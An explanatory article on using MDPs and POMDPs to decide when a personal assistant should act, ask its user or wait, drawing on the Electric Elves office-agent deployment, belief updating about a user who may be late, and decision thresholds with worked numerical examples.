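# Partially observable Markov decision processes for an assistant's autonomy decisions when the user's state is uncertain

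## What does an assistant have to decide, and why can it not see what it needs to know?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must make a series of choices but cannot see the state of the thing it is acting on. Researchers have applied it to robots planning a path, networks of sensors tracking a target, and software assistants that do chores for a person. For an assistant, the hidden state is the user state, which consists of where the user is, how far she has got with her work, whether she is paying attention, what she wants, and whether she would mind an interruption. The right action usually depends on these facts.

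An assistant must repeatedly decide whether to act on its own, ask the user, hand her the decision, or wait. This choice is the autonomy decision. An agent has adjustable autonomy if it can vary how much it decides itself and how much it leaves to people. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes adjustable autonomy as the strategies an agent uses to choose whether it, its user or another agent should decide at a key moment.

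A user who may be late for a meeting is one example. *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*, a news story from the University of Southern California (USC) Viterbi School of Engineering, tells how the computer scientist Milind Tambe went to the airport to pick up a visitor and got stuck in traffic with a meeting coming up. His software assistant tracked him by GPS, which showed that he could not arrive in time, and Tambe did not have to intervene. These assistants usually warned the other participants.

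That case was easy because a man in airport traffic clearly won't make the meeting on time. Suppose instead that it is five minutes to three and GPS shows him in his office. He may be picking up his papers, stuck on the phone, or he may have forgotten the meeting. If the assistant tells the others he is coming and he isn't, they all sit and wait. If it delays the meeting by 15 minutes when he was about to walk in, it disrupts everyone's afternoon for nothing. It could ask him, but he might not answer before the meeting is due to start at three.

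### A policy is a lookup by state

The simplest formal treatment of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. A state is a complete description of whatever matters to the decision at one moment, for instance "user in her office, five minutes to go, meeting not yet delayed". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as ask, wait or delay. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, which can be negative, for instance when the action interrupts the user or keeps a room full of people waiting. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If history matters (say, two earlier delays have already annoyed everyone), the modeller has to include it in the state.

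A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and finding it takes some lookahead, because asking a question now pays off only through what happens later. The standard method, value iteration, computes a value V for each state:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. So the value of a state is the reward of the best action there plus the average value of what may follow. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards. For a meeting with a deadline, the computation can start at the last moment, when no choice remains, and work backwards. The agent can do all of this in advance, so afterwards it only has to look up its current state and take the action listed there.

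An MDP can model uncertainty about what will happen next, but it assumes that the agent knows the current state. Suppose the policy table lists "ask" for when the user is in her office and "delay 15 minutes" for when she is away, and her GPS device is lying on her desk. She may be sitting beside it or she may be across town, and the table has no entry for when the agent is unsure which. The agent could act as if the likelier state were certain, but then it would treat a 55 per cent guess the same as a 99 per cent near-certainty, and the guess probably calls for more caution. A POMDP instead bases the action on a belief, which is the agent's probability distribution over the possible states.

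### Why the user is hard to see

The best-documented early attempt to handle this problem is Electric Elves, a system of personal assistants that USC's Information Sciences Institute ran in its own offices from 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the agents were considerably uncertain about users' intentions and sometimes about their location, even though users had GPS units attached to their Palm VII handhelds. A user's progress on a task is even harder to measure. *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains* (Varakantham, 2007), a doctoral thesis from the same university that deals partly with office assistants, notes that an agent has difficulty finding out exactly how far a user has got, or whether a colleague is free to take over the task.

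Better sensors would help with location and perhaps with progress, but they would reveal little about intentions, which may have no outward sign until the person acts on them. For example, a user's willingness to give next week's research talk is part of her state, but no device measures it. Electric Elves recorded capability and willingness separately when an agent put its user forward for a talk, and a user could well be able to give the talk but unwilling to do so.

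An agent that emails a question may not know whether the user has read it, so silence could mean that she is thinking, is busy or never saw the message. How much the agent can infer from silence depends on the channel. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a dialog box on the user's workstation, an hour for a message to a Palm handheld and about two days for a question about whether she wanted to present at a research meeting. Ten minutes without a reply is fairly informative in the first case and close to meaningless in the other two.

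Each question takes the user's time, so the assistant cannot solve the problem just by asking more often. In the office-task problem that Varakantham describes, an answer reveals the user's exact progress, but asking disturbs her, and she answers only with some probability.

An agent is not permitted to collect some kinds of evidence, and should not be permitted to collect others. Electric Elves posted its users' locations on a web page. Co-workers found this useful for tracking people down, but Scerri and colleagues concede that users felt they had less privacy. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, lists the deployment as *Incident 44* and classes it as a violation of the office's privacy and social norms, because the agents published people's whereabouts and revealed a ranking of employees by value. If a user switches the tracking off, the agent loses its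 best evidence about where she is but still has to decide what to do about the three o'clock meeting.

### Electric Elves and its first approach

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of agents that began running around the clock on 1 June 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which reached its user through workstations, handhelds and mobile phones. If a user was running late, her Friday could reschedule the meeting and inform the other Fridays, which told their own users. Ten people in one research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others.

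Friday faced four autonomy decisions. It had to judge whether its user would attend a meeting on time, whether its user was willing to take on an open role such as presenter, and whether to order lunch and what to order. The group chose its presenters by auction, so the agent running an auction also had to decide when to stop waiting for bids and assign the slot. Scerri and colleagues call the meeting decision the hardest and the most frequent. It is also the decision where inaction visibly harms others, because they are kept waiting for the meeting.

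The group first tried to learn the answers from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user what she would prefer and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, used these records to build two decision trees, one for what to do and one for whether to do it without asking. A similar method had worked in an earlier meeting scheduler, and the first tests looked promising.

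When the second tree indicated that the user should decide and the user did not respond, Friday waited indefinitely, leaving the other attendees at the meeting location with no word from it. The developers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted on its own. Performance improved, but once the system was in continuous use it produced some failures that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit ran out and forced a choice. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a learned rule that did not factor in the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give,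 after it overgeneralised and the time limit ran out.

In two of these cases, the forced cancellation and the unwanted presentation, the agent took an action it had poor grounds for because it received no answer. Scerri and colleagues trace the problem to what they call one-shot transfers of control. The agent either decides alone or hands the decision over and waits, and a time limit only adds a second rigid transfer in the other direction. They find the same either/or choice in earlier research on adjustable autonomy, whether the agent handed over control when the expected benefit was higher, when uncertainty was high or when a mistake could do serious harm.

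### Letting control change hands more than once

Their alternative was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions that either give the decision to someone or change the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time. They write strategies as strings of letters, where A means the agent decides, H means the human user decides, and D means the agent changes the arrangements, for example by delaying the meeting. With ADH, the agent first tries to decide. If it cannot decide in time, it delays the meeting, at some inconvenience to the others, and then hands the decision to the user. With H(5)A, the agent asks the user and decides alone if she has not answered within five minutes. The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

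In this notation the failed system followed H(5)A whenever it had learned to hand a decision over. To compare that with other strategies one needs four quantities: the expected quality Q of a decision by the user or by the agent, the probability that the user answers by a given time, the cost W(t) to the team of having no decision until time t, and the cost and benefit of a delay. For the strategy HA, where the agent takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

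EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t. The first term applies when the user answers before T, and the second when she doesn't and the agent has to decide.

The formula shows what was wrong with a fixed five-minute limit. Scerri and colleagues assume that an answer is equally likely to arrive in any minute, given that it has not arrived yet. With their average response time of five minutes at a workstation, a user answers within the limit about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an average of an hour on a handheld. So for a user out of the office, "ask, then act" was almost the same as acting without asking, for important meetings as much as for trivial ones.

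Under the rule that Scerri and colleagues derive, the agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the gap in quality between the user's decision and its own. If that harm does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, the case for waiting never weakens, so an agent that was right to hand over the decision should wait forever. Meetings are different because the harm grows quickly once people have assembled. A delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is middling, because a user who almost never answers won't use the extra time and one who answers promptly doesn't need it.

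Scerri and colleagues worked out the expected utility of four simple strategies for different meetings and user locations, and set beside them the strategy that their final system chose:

| Meeting and user location | A | H | HA | HDA | System's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, active participant, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, active participant, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
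| Small, active participant, at meeting location | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, passive participant, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, passive participant, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, passive participant, at meeting location | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and their size probably means little, but their sign shows that asking and then waiting without limit is a bad idea in every row. Asking first and keeping the right to step in is much better than acting alone in five of the six rows. It gains nothing in the row where the user is away and unlikely to answer, and the penalty for keeping a large meeting waiting grows fast. The system itself tended to delay first, because it allowed for the user moving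 about and some of the uncertainty could clear up in the meantime. The simple calculation doesn't capture this because it holds her location fixed.

### The MDP that chose the strategy

The best strategy changed with the user's location and the kind of meeting, so no single string of letters would work in every case. Scerri and colleagues instead built an MDP whose policy picks the next step in each situation. Its state records who currently holds the decision, any response from the user, the time relative to the meeting, the originally scheduled time, the meeting's status and the user's location. A single meeting has 2,800 states, mostly because the designers divided time very finely. The assistant can ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce whether the user will attend.

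The reward function adds rewards for getting an answer from the user and for the meeting taking place, with a further reward if the user attends. It subtracts penalties for keeping attendees waiting for a late user, for contacting the user, and for moving the meeting from its original time. The contact penalty is higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on the screen. The rescheduling penalty depends on factors such as the number of attendees and the length of the delay, and it becomes prohibitive at the fourth rescheduling.

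Each of these terms roughly addresses one of the earlier failures. The reward function scores one long delay higher than a string of five-minute ones, so Friday would not move a meeting 50 times again. The penalty for a wrongful cancellation is large enough that Friday asks before it cancels. For one class of meetings, Scerri and colleagues describe a policy in which Friday first asks the user, waits if no answer comes, and then delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

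They also varied the weights in the reward function and counted the states in which the resulting policy was to ask. As the penalty for changing a meeting increased, the agent consulted its user more at first and then less. When the penalty is small, the agent can delay a meeting without much risk of regret, and when it is very large, the agent can be confident that it should not. The agent asks in the most states when the penalty is between these extremes, where its own judgement is least reliable.

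The MDP was not always necessary. Auction costs and bidding patterns hardly changed from week to week, and the group found that a fixed HA strategy, written in three lines of code, would have closed the recorded auctions within a few hours of when the MDP did.

### What users could forbid

Users wanted some say in the agent's decisions, but most people cannot express their wishes as transition probabilities, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for entering safety constraints. A user could forbid a state, forbid an action in certain states, or require the agent, Friday, to reach a state or take an action. Some users ruled out rescheduling any meeting to lunchtime. Others specified situations in which Friday could only ask. One constraint prevented Friday from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees whether the user was coming.

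The agent's policy must have zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden state, so the planning algorithm works backwards and also removes any action that might lead to one. Ten constraints pooled from all the users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the meeting MDP and cut the time to compute a policy by 28 per cent. No individual user was able or willing to supply as many as ten, so most decisions were still left to the MDP.

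A constraint of this sort is only as reliable as the agent's information about the state. Suppose a user requires Friday to always ask her when she is in her office at meeting time. If Friday wrongly records her as being elsewhere, the constraint does not apply, and Friday may cancel the meeting without asking, even though she is at her desk.

### Two assessments of the result

Scerri and colleagues judged the MDP a success. Over several months it made many thousands of autonomy decisions, and they found these consistently sensible despite unpredictable users and limited sensing. After it replaced the decision trees, none of the catastrophic errors came back, and the remaining mistakes were typically as minor as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, Friday delayed at least half of the delayed meetings by itself. This evidence is informal, because all three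 authors were among the users, the comparison is between one system and its predecessor, and they acknowledge that user feedback is too subjective to make it easy to say whether a decision was the best one. Some users had also adapted to the agent, for instance by turning up a minute or two early in case it decided that they were late.

A later retrospective, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), still calls the deployment successful but focuses on what went wrong. Its lessons concern privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms in an office, which it describes as issues that nobody had anticipated in a project originally about coordination among software agents.

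The most important objection for the choice of model came from Varakantham, whose thesis adviser was Tambe. He argues that research on personal assistants, such as the work of Scerri and colleagues, has mostly relied on MDPs, which ignore errors in what the agent observes. He says this could make the agent perform significantly worse, or else force the designer to make unrealistic assumptions about what the agent can sense. He had already worked with Rajiv Maheswaran and Tambe on making POMDPs fast enough for assistants, in *Exploiting Belief Bounds* (2005).

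The design of Friday's MDP confirms what he says about the assumptions. It has no explicit estimate of when the user will arrive. It uses her location as a proxy, treats that location as known, and derives from it how late she is likely to be. The model includes uncertainty about where she will go next and the chance that she won't answer a question, but not the chance that the agent has her current location wrong. It also assumes that any answer she gives is correct.

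It is less clear whether this did much harm in practice, and Varakantham says only that performance could "potentially" suffer. A rough location was often good enough for meetings, and where the agent's judgement was poor, the reward function steered it towards asking or delaying, mistakes that do little harm. The objection seems stronger for facts with no such proxy. In one of Varakantham's examples, an agent tracks a task through five levels of completion and sometimes sees the level above the true one. A reading of 75 per cent can then come from a user who is three quarters done or only halfway, and the right action may be to leave the first alone and find help for the second.

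## How does a POMDP represent a user who cannot be observed directly?

A progress reading of 75 per cent is of little use to an assistant that has no idea how often such readings are wrong. A POMDP adds this missing piece to the MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP as an MDP with two further parts, a set of possible observations and an observation function. The agent also needs a starting belief, and either a horizon or a discount factor to settle how much the future counts. For an assistant that looks after a meeting, the parts might be as follows:

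| Part | Symbol | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | S | The user is late, or she is on time |
| Actions | A | Wait, ask her, delay the meeting |
| Transition function | T(s, a, s′) | The chance that something holds up a punctual user in the next few minutes |
| Reward function | R(s, a) | The cost of disturbing her, or of keeping a room full of people waiting |
| Observations | Ω | A location reading, a reply, no reply |
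| Observation function | O(s′, a, o) | The chance that the location reading is "far" if she is late |
| Initial belief | b₀ | The chance that she is late, before any evidence about today |
| Horizon or discount factor | h or γ | The number of decisions left before the meeting starts |

The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observation o when the agent has taken action a and the state is now s′. It depends on the action because the agent can get an answer from the user only if it asks a question.

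A meeting has a natural horizon, but an assistant that runs all year does not, so its POMDP uses a discount factor γ instead. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. A discount factor of 0.99 would suit an assistant whose user has a one per cent chance of switching it off for good at each step.

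### What the user does and what the agent sees

The transition function describes how the user's state changes after an action or as time passes, and the observation function describes how a signal relates to her state. Varakantham's office assistant faces uncertainty in both. In one time step a user may complete two units of work or none, and even a perfect progress meter would not let the agent predict which. The agent may also misread her progress, even if she has stopped working. Better sensors would reduce these misreadings but not the variation in how much she completes, which depends on how steady her habits are.

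Many events that affect an assistant's decisions happen regardless of what it does. Spaan's (2006) University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Approximate planning under uncertainty in partially observable environments*, describes an office robot that delivers mail. At every step there is a 5 per cent chance that new mail has arrived, whatever the robot does, and the transition function includes this probability. A phone call that keeps the user at her desk is a similar outside event for an assistant, so "wait" needs transition probabilities just as much as "delay the meeting" does.

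Spaan traces the observation problem to two sources. Several states can produce the same reading, and one state can produce different readings. An empty office looks the same whether the user is walking to the meeting or has gone home, and checking the office again won't help. A GPS receiver that gives a slightly different position every time is less of a problem, since the agent can take several readings and independent errors tend to cancel out.

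Asking a question involves both the transition function and the observation function. The reply is an observation, but if the user had forgotten the meeting, the question may also remind them to set off, which changes the state. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this important because, in general, every action both changes the world and reveals something about it.

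### Predict, then correct

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation can perform badly. Spaan describes a problem with two states that look identical to the agent. One action moves the agent out of the first state, and the other moves it out of the second. The agent gains a point when it moves and loses a point when it stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would collect 10 points in total. An agent that always takes the same action gets −8 at best, and one that chooses at random gets 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and get at least 8.

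Memory is therefore valuable, but a full record of actions and observations grows without limit. The belief replaces this record with one probability per state. After an agent with belief b takes action a and observes o, it can compute its new belief b′ in two steps.

The first step is to predict the new state before looking at the observation. The user can reach state s′ from any state s she may have been in, so the agent adds up the routes and weights each by how probable its starting point was:

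b̄(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The second step is to correct the prediction in the light of o. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(s′ | o, a, b) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The term Pr(s′ | a, b) is the prediction b̄(s′). The model assumes that an observation depends only on the action and the state it led to, so the old belief drops out of Pr(o | s′, a, b), which leaves O(s′, a, o). The new belief is therefore

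b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all states s′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability the agent assigned to this observation before receiving it, which the agent needs when it plans ahead.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look alike, and it starts with a belief of one third in each of them. It then tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west, though it stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row. The prediction step gives one third to the goal. But the robot does not see the goal, so the correction removes that third and rescales the rest, leaving beliefs of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 across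 the row. After another move east with no goal in sight, the belief in the easternmost square is 0.736, so the robot has learned a good deal about its position purely from not seeing the goal.

The belief can become less certain over time. Spaan describes a robot in a corridor with three identical doors. It works out roughly where it is after seeing two doors in succession, then moves on, sees only bare corridor and becomes less certain again. An assistant also becomes less certain of the user's location between readings, because the prediction step widens the area where the user probably is. How fast this area widens depends on the transition function. Varakantham remarks that a user is very unlikely to be five miles away in five seconds' time, so a reading continues to rule out most of the map for a while.

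### A user who may be late

The following example uses invented numbers. A meeting starts in a few minutes, and the user is either on time or late, meaning she won't arrive by the start. Before seeing any evidence, the assistant gives "late" a probability of 0.3. It can read a location signal that is either "far" or "near". The signal is "far" with probability 0.8 if she is late and 0.1 if she is on time.

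We assume for now that whether she is late does not change while the assistant gathers evidence. The prediction step then leaves the belief in "late" at 0.3, and only the correction step changes it. If the signal is "far", the numerator for "late" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the numerator for "on time" is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The belief in "late" rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.774. If the signal is "near", the numerators are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the belief falls to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.087.

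Even after "far", there is more than a one in five chance that she will be on time. The signal is eight times as probable for a late user as for a punctual one, but punctual users were more common to begin with. An assistant that treated "far" as meaning "late" would ignore how common punctual users are.

Suppose instead that a punctual user has a 10 per cent chance of being held up before the signal arrives, and that a late user stays late. The prediction step raises the belief that the user is late from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37. A "far" reading then raises it to about 0.825 rather than 0.774.

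### Silence as an observation

The assistant can also ask the user whether she will be on time. Suppose that late users answer before the assistant's next decision with probability 0.4 and punctual users with probability 0.8, perhaps because a late user is more likely to be driving or stuck in another meeting. Suppose also that every answer is truthful. An answer then settles the matter, but the assistant learns something even if none comes. Silence has probability 0.6 if she is late and 0.2 if she is on time, so the belief in "late" rises from 0.3 to

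0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.5625

She has gone from probably punctual to slightly more likely late than not, without sending a word. Starting from 0.3 each time, these are all the possible results of reading the signal or asking the question:

| Action and observation | Probability if late | Probability if on time | Overall probability | New belief in "late" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
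| Read signal: "far" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.774 |
| Read signal: "near" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.087 |
| Ask: "I'll be late" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Ask: "I'll be on time" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Ask: no answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.5625 |

For each action, the new beliefs, weighted by their overall probabilities, must still average 0.3, because an agent that expected a reading to raise its belief should have raised it already.

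Silence changes the belief here only because late and punctual users answer at different rates. If both answered with probability 0.6, silence would leave the belief at 0.3. In Electric Elves, a user's silence could not change the assistant's estimate of her location, because the MDP treated it as known.

The length of the silence matters too. Suppose a punctual user is at her desk and replies in five minutes on average, while a late user has only her handheld and takes an hour, which are the Electric Elves averages. Suppose also that each user's chance of replying stays the same from minute to minute. One minute of silence raises the belief in "late" from 0.3 to 0.34, but ten minutes raise it to 0.73. A model that treats "no answer yet" as the same observation regardless of the wait misses this difference.

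The assistant can combine evidence by using the belief after one observation as the starting point for the next. "Far" followed by silence takes the belief to 0.911, and "near" followed by silence takes it to 0.222. This assumes that the observations are independent given the state, which is easy to violate. If the assistant asks twice and gets no answer either time, the same calculation gives 0.794. But if her phone battery is flat, the second silence was certain to follow the first and adds no information. Including whether her phone is off in the state fixes this, but doubles the number of states.

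### Why the belief is enough

An assistant ends up with a belief of 0.911 whether it sees "far" and then gets no answer, or gets no answer and then sees "far". Two assistants with these different histories have no reason to act differently if they have the same time left before the meeting.

In every POMDP, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and each observation depends only on the action and the state it led to. The past can therefore affect the future only through the present state, and the belief contains everything the agent has learned about that state. Two agents with the same belief who take the same action will agree on the probability of each observation, and if they then observe the same thing, their new beliefs will also match. Statisticians call a summary with this property, such as the belief, a sufficient statistic.

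The agent can therefore treat its belief as the state of a new MDP. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in this new problem is hidden. The actions are the same as before. An action leads from the present belief to one new belief for each possible observation, with the probability of that observation. In the example, asking leads from 0.3 to 1, 0 or 0.5625, with probabilities 0.12, 0.56 and 0.32. The reward for an action is its average over the states the user may be in:

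ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a)

And the value of a belief follows the same pattern as the value of a state in an ordinary MDP, where b′ is the belief that results from action a and observation o:

V(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ · Σ Pr(o | a, b) · V(b′) ]

The sum runs over the possible observations. Because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1, a policy can no longer be a finite table with one row per state.

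Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent with a correct model cannot earn reward merely by believing that things are going well, although the formula for ρ seems to allow it, because the agent's beliefs are then the true probabilities of the states. This argument depends on the numbers in the model being accurate.

Averaging the reward also extends prohibitions to cases where the agent is uncertain. Varakantham lets users forbid an action in certain states by giving it a reward of minus infinity there. If the agent gives such a state any nonzero probability, the average is also minus infinity, so it will take the action only when it is certain that the action is allowed. This fixes a flaw in Friday's safety constraints, which failed when Friday was wrong about its user's location. But an agent with noisy sensors is rarely certain, so a rule meant for one situation could ban the action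 almost everywhere.

### Where the model came from

The mathematics of POMDPs is much older than software assistants. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with proving that the belief is sufficient for a wide class of control problems. Spaan dates Drake's work to 1962. Histories of the subject often start with Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Monahan illustrates the difference between an MDP and a POMDP with a frog that jumps between lily pads. In the POMDP, fog covers the pond, so the frog is no longer sure which pad it is on.

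Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, gave an algorithm for computing the best policy when a limited number of decisions remain. Their example was machine maintenance, where the controller sees the machine's output but not its internal condition. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the model in the 1990s. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, presented it as a formal basis for planning problems in their field and found the existing algorithms highly inefficient. Their 1998 paper sets out the version used here.

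### Where the numbers come from

All the probabilities in a POMDP must be known in advance. Monahan stresses that only the current state is unknown in such a model, and he distinguishes it from decision problems in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. Someone therefore has to supply the 0.3, the 0.8 and the 0.1 before the assistant can update its belief about the user.

Designers can estimate the initial belief from logs. If a user was late for 6 of her last 20 meetings, the estimate is 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.52. With 75 late arrivals in 250 meetings, the interval narrows to between 0.25 and 0.36. After seven months, some Electric Elves users had about 20 logged meetings and others had about 250, so an assistant may have to use data from other users until it has enough from its own. If no late user in the log ever had a "near" reading,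 raw counts give a "near" reading from a late user a probability of zero. A single "near" would then reduce the estimated probability that the user is late to zero, whatever other evidence the assistant had. Designers usually add a small amount to every count to prevent this.

The observation function is harder to estimate from logs, because it requires cases in which someone later found out the true state. This is easy for lateness, since it eventually becomes clear whether the person arrived. There may be no such record of a user's willingness to give a talk, so the designer has to ask her or rely on the judgement of people who know her.

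Designers can also combine judgement with data. *Designing POMDP Models of Socially Situated Tasks* describes robots that interact with people and treat their intentions as a hidden part of the state. Designers use rules about how actions and intentions affect behaviour to structure the transition function, then adjust the function using data from people interacting with each other. These data can be collected before the robot is built, but people may not treat a machine as they treat each other.

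An agent can also learn some of the model's probabilities while it works. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, model a person whom a robot asks for help by how likely she is to be available and how likely her answer is to be right. Their algorithm estimates both during the robot's task, without needing anyone who always answers correctly. In their tests, its estimates came close to the true values.

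The designer can also make the unknown number part of the hidden state. For example, the model can include two types of user, one who usually answers and one who rarely does, and the assistant can use the belief update to estimate which type this user is. A single unanswered question then raises both the probability that she is late and the probability that she rarely answers, and the assistant may need several meetings to tell the two apart.

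## When should the assistant act, ask or wait?

An assistant's best action depends on both the probability of each user state and the harm each mistake would do. If the probability that the user will be late is 0.3, delaying the meeting, asking her or doing nothing could each be right, depending on those harms. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out this kind of choice for LookOut, a program that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

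### Where the lines cross

Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. Acting has one utility if she wants it and another if she doesn't, so the expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

Plotted against p, this is a straight line. Not acting gives another straight line, which is higher when p is near 0 and lower when p is near 1. The lines cross at a threshold p*, and the program should act only when p is above it. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

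p* = H / (H + M)

Here H is the harm of acting when the user didn't want it, and M is the harm of failing to act when she did. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If an unwanted action is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the program should act only when p is above 0.9.

The threshold for acting depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of her work. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

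Asking adds a third line. It usually lies above the line for acting when the user doesn't want the help, because a needless question annoys her less than a needless action. When she does want the help, it lies below, because she would have preferred the program to act without asking. The single threshold then splits into two, and the program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, though setting thresholds still involves an implicit judgement about harms.

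LookOut could also do only part of a job. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar to the most relevant week and let the user do the rest. In the same analysis, a partial action like this is another line showing expected utility.

### The late user, with costs

The example of the user who may be late needs some costs, which are again invented. Delaying the meeting costs 1 if she is late and 4 if she is on time. Doing nothing, which here means letting the meeting start as planned, costs 10 if she is late and nothing if she is on time. Asking costs 1 for the disturbance. Suppose for now that she always answers, truthfully and in time. The assistant then delays the meeting if she says she will be late, for a total cost of 2, and otherwise leaves it alone, for a total cost of 1. If p is now the probability that she is late, the expected costs are:

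| Action | Cost if late | Cost if on time | Expected cost | At p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 |
| Delay the meeting | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3p | 3.1 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 2 | 1 | 1 + p | 1.3 |

Doing nothing and asking have the same expected loss when 10p = 1 + p, or p = 1/9 (about 0.111). Asking and delaying have the same expected loss when 1 + p = 4 − 3p, or p = 0.75. So the assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.111, ask when it is between 0.111 and 0.75, and delay the meeting when it is above 0.75. At p = 0.3, the expected loss from asking is less than half that of either alternative.

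If the assistant couldn't ask, its only threshold would be 4/13, or about 0.308, by the formula above. A needless delay does 4 units of harm. When a delay is justified, failing to delay does 9 units more harm than delaying, which itself does 1. At a belief of 0.3, an assistant that can't ask is therefore almost indifferent between delaying and not delaying, since each has an expected harm of about 3 units.

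*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, extends this analysis to any finite list of actions. The best action can change only where two lines cross. If we order the actions from least to most intrusive, and each one gains at least as much from a real need as the one before it, the best action never becomes less intrusive as the probability of a need rises. The three actions in the example meet this condition.

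They also warn that a fixed threshold on the probability of a need is not always optimal. The best action at a given probability can also depend on how good the available help is and how hard the action is to undo. A threshold of 0.75 for delaying a team meeting would probably be too low for delaying a meeting with the division director.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from an observation or answer, before subtracting the loss incurred in getting it. In the example, when the probability that she is late is 0.3, the assistant's best option without asking is to do nothing, which has an expected loss of 3. If it knew whether she was late, its loss would be 1 when she was and 0 when she wasn't, or 0.3 on average. The value of her answer is therefore 2.7. Asking adds a loss of 1, so it reduces the total expected loss by 1.7.

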